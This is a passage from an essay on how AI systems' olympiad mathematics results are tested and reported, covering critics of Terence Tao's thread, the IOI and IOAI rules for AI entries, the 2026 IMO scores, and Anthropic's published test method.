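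### Objections to the thread

Many critics read the thread as a verdict on OpenAI. One forum commenter argued that, unless the company was lying, most of the changes Tao described did not apply to its run, because nobody had rewritten the questions, supplied tools, intervened or picked answers by hand. OpenAI's account supports the claims about questions and tools, but it leaves out hints and how the proofs were chosen, so the commenter was assuming the rest. Nobody outside the company could check any of these claims.

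Another commenter replied that Tao was trying to improve general practice, so that developers would register their attempts and the public would hear about failures too. That seems the better reading, since Tao named no company. The objection still applies to anyone who cites the thread to dismiss OpenAI's result, because a list of ways to inflate a score is not evidence that a particular developer used them.

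Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Tao's points were valid but barely changed the conclusion. He compared the argument over test conditions to correcting the grammar of a talking horse. He wrote that 99.99% of high-school students would almost always score zero even if they had every aid Tao described except proof assistants, internet searches and hints strong enough to earn a mark. He quoted an estimate that about 20 of the 17 million American high-school students are at gold-medal level.

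Tao and Mowshowitz can both be right, because they have different students in mind. Tao imagined an olympiad team that sometimes misses bronze. Extra days and teamwork could plausibly lift such a team to gold without helping a typical teenager at all. The conditions therefore matter a great deal for deciding which of two systems is better, though they hardly affect whether a machine has done something very few people can do. Mowshowitz agreed that the concerns apply mainly to such comparisons. His argument also requires that the systems had no outside tools or internet access, which he took as confirmed, though the confirmation came from the companies.

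Mowshowitz disagreed more directly about parallel work. He considered it fair if OpenAI ran many processes at once, since an AI system can do the same in real use. He did not object to a separate category with limited computing. His position is sensible for someone who wants to know what a system can do regardless of cost, but anyone paying for the computing also needs to know how many processes there were.

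In another online discussion, a participant doubted that the olympiad's limits make sense for machines and suggested that solving a well-studied open problem would be a more decisive milestone. AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics, with proofs that computers have checked step by step. Those proofs are correct regardless of how many attempts or how much computing or human help they took.

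A few forum commenters speculated about why Tao wrote the thread. One said he was in denial, then conceded that the word was too strong. Others guessed that he was angry with OpenAI for putting publicity ahead of good science and good manners, but anger at the announcement cannot explain his post asking for a controlled test, which he wrote before OpenAI had announced anything.

The commenter who had suggested denial also complained about emphasis, and that complaint has held up better. The commenter argued that people should treat competition mathematics as solved and ask what came next. Another commenter thought "solved" was premature but expected consistent scores of 42 before long, which the leading models were achieving a year later.

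A commenter also accused Tao of inconsistency, because he had outlined a comparison between AI and contestants only a month earlier in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Terence Tao*). The commenter quoted his remark that "the outputs will have to be graded by the same judges" and asked why the comparison had become unfair as soon as AI could compete.

But the interview was about an event that somebody would have to organise, and nobody organised one in 2025. The commenter had a smaller point, since Tao asked for more in July than in June.

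### What the 2025 problems could show

According to Epoch AI, better test conditions would not have made the 2025 exam much more informative. The results only place the systems between 25 and 50 on Evan Chen's difficulty scale, a very wide gap.

AI systems had already solved problems inside that gap. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and by May 2025 Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the American national olympiad. Five easier problems could not show whether the new language models had caught up with AlphaProof. *IMO 2025* adds that the exam varies so much from year to year that a fair comparison with the previous year's models is practically impossible.

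Epoch AI considered the systems' reliability a real accomplishment. With only one submission per problem, each system produced five proofs without a logical gap. But hidden selection of answers by staff would make a system look more reliable than it is, and neither company disclosed enough to rule that out. Whether Epoch AI's main lesson from the contest holds therefore depends on the conditions Tao was asking about.

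### Contest rules since the thread

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, soon faced the same problem. Its committee began meeting in Bolivia on 23 July 2025, four days after Tao's thread. According to the minutes (IOI, 2025), one member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning. The IOI's invitations to AI companies had come out of sponsorship talks that did not involve the full committee. One company was to compete on site and two remotely, and nobody had signed an agreement.

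Within days the committee had drafted rules on what the companies could say:

- The on-site company could state that IOI staff had verified its entry, with no meaningful human interaction.
- The remote companies were on their honour, and had to state that nobody had verified or supervised their entries for human interaction.
- All of them had to keep to the students' time and submission limits, get the IOI's approval before publishing, and wait a week after the closing ceremony.

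The committee also asked the companies for a detailed account of any human interaction. Under these rules, a remote company would have to say in its announcement that nobody had checked for human help. But the rules did not limit computing power or require anyone to publish a poor score.

Delegates discussed the idea later in the event and supported an AI competition by 32 votes to 1 in a straw poll, with a strong preference for allowing only on-site entries. The IOI's scientific committee also recommended accepting only on-site results as official, to rule out uncontrolled human intervention and leaked tasks. Progress was slow after that. IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* record that the president intended to hold an AI contest in 2026 and that the secretary pointed out the committee had not agreed to one. The committee formed a working group, and one member said the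 group would need a clear plan by June.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence wrote much fuller rules for a separate AI track at its 2026 event. Companies had to register by 15 July for competition days on 4 and 6 August. The IOAI rules cover each of Tao's seven changes to some extent:

| Tao's change | Rule in the 2026 AI track |
|---|---|
| Extra time | Six hours for three problems; companies are expected to publish cost and token counts |
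| Reworded problems | Companies declare human-written prompts |
| Tools | Companies declare internet access, code execution, search and private tools |
| Pooled work | Companies declare the use of multiple agents |
| Hints | People may start the run and restart failed services, but may not correct or improve answers |
| Picking the best attempt | At most 50 submissions per problem |
| Silent withdrawal | Advance registration; the organisers rank every entry |

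The jury gives awards only to models it can run itself to reproduce the result. A private model gets a ranking but no medal. This rule is stricter than anything in Tao's thread, and it would have denied OpenAI's unreleased model a medal in 2025.

The rules have weak points. Each company runs its own model, so the ban on human help partly depends on trust, although the ranking shows which entries' processes the jury verified. Companies declare the tools a run used rather than committing to a set-up beforehand. They may also nominate members of the track's jury, subject to approval, although the scientific committee and board make the binding decisions. The track is not a direct model for the IMO, because software scores its tasks and nobody has to judge a written proof.

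The IMO also had firmer arrangements for AI companies in 2026. Two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems after the students' exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that it had sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Perfect scores were no longer surprising, as the investor Deedy Das reported that four other models each scored the full 42 points in his own test.

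Those arrangements meet much of the test that Tao described in June 2025, but few details are public. AFP did not report how long the time limit was or how many attempts were allowed. The items for 2026 in IMO's *News* (2026) include neither rules for AI entries nor a list of AI scores. Without a list of entrants, readers cannot tell what share of the entries two perfect scores represent.

Some contests take money from the AI companies they would be testing, which raises a question about who should be the arbiter. IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* (2026) describes OpenAI as a Diamond sponsor of the IMO Association. There is no sign that sponsorship has influenced any marking, and in 2025 the coordinators were quite willing to criticise AI companies. The IOI's treasurer called the sums from AI companies substantial and kept the exact amounts private.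 Sponsors of the artificial intelligence olympiad may enter two models free of charge, and other organisations only one. Sponsorship makes published rules more important, because outsiders can use them to check that every entrant got the same treatment.

### Tests outside the olympiads

Outsiders may be unable to see the conditions of a test even when its organisers are independent. Mathematicians set the research-level problems for First Proof, so the AI companies had no say in the questions, but the organisers did not control what help the companies used. In Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?*, a journalist said of the first round that outsiders could not see how the companies had worked or, in some cases, the full transcripts. Nor did anyone know how far the companies had consulted human mathematicians.

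A developer can do better than this in its own test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July 2026. Anthropic had the model write four separate solutions to each of that year's six IMO problems, with no tools or scaffold. Three AI models judged each solution, which counted as correct only if all three accepted it, and all 24 passed. Human experts then marked one solution per problem and gave each one 7 points. Anthropic had specified beforehand that they would mark the first solution in the packet.

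Specifying the solution beforehand prevents anyone from choosing the best of the four. Here the choice would have made no difference to the score, because all four solutions to every problem passed. The 24 passes are also good evidence of reliability. If each solution had an independent 90% chance of being correct, all 24 would be correct only about 8% of the time, so the true rate is probably above 90%, unless the judges were too lenient. Two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, but the human experts agreed with them on the six solutions the experts marked.

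The test included one allowance that students do not get. When an attempt reached its 256,000-token limit, Anthropic ran it again with the model set to think less. One solution came from such a rerun, and counting it as a failure would still leave 23 correct solutions out of 24. Anthropic published the method together with the score, eight days after the students' second exam, so even this careful test is the kind of result that Tao had declined to discuss.
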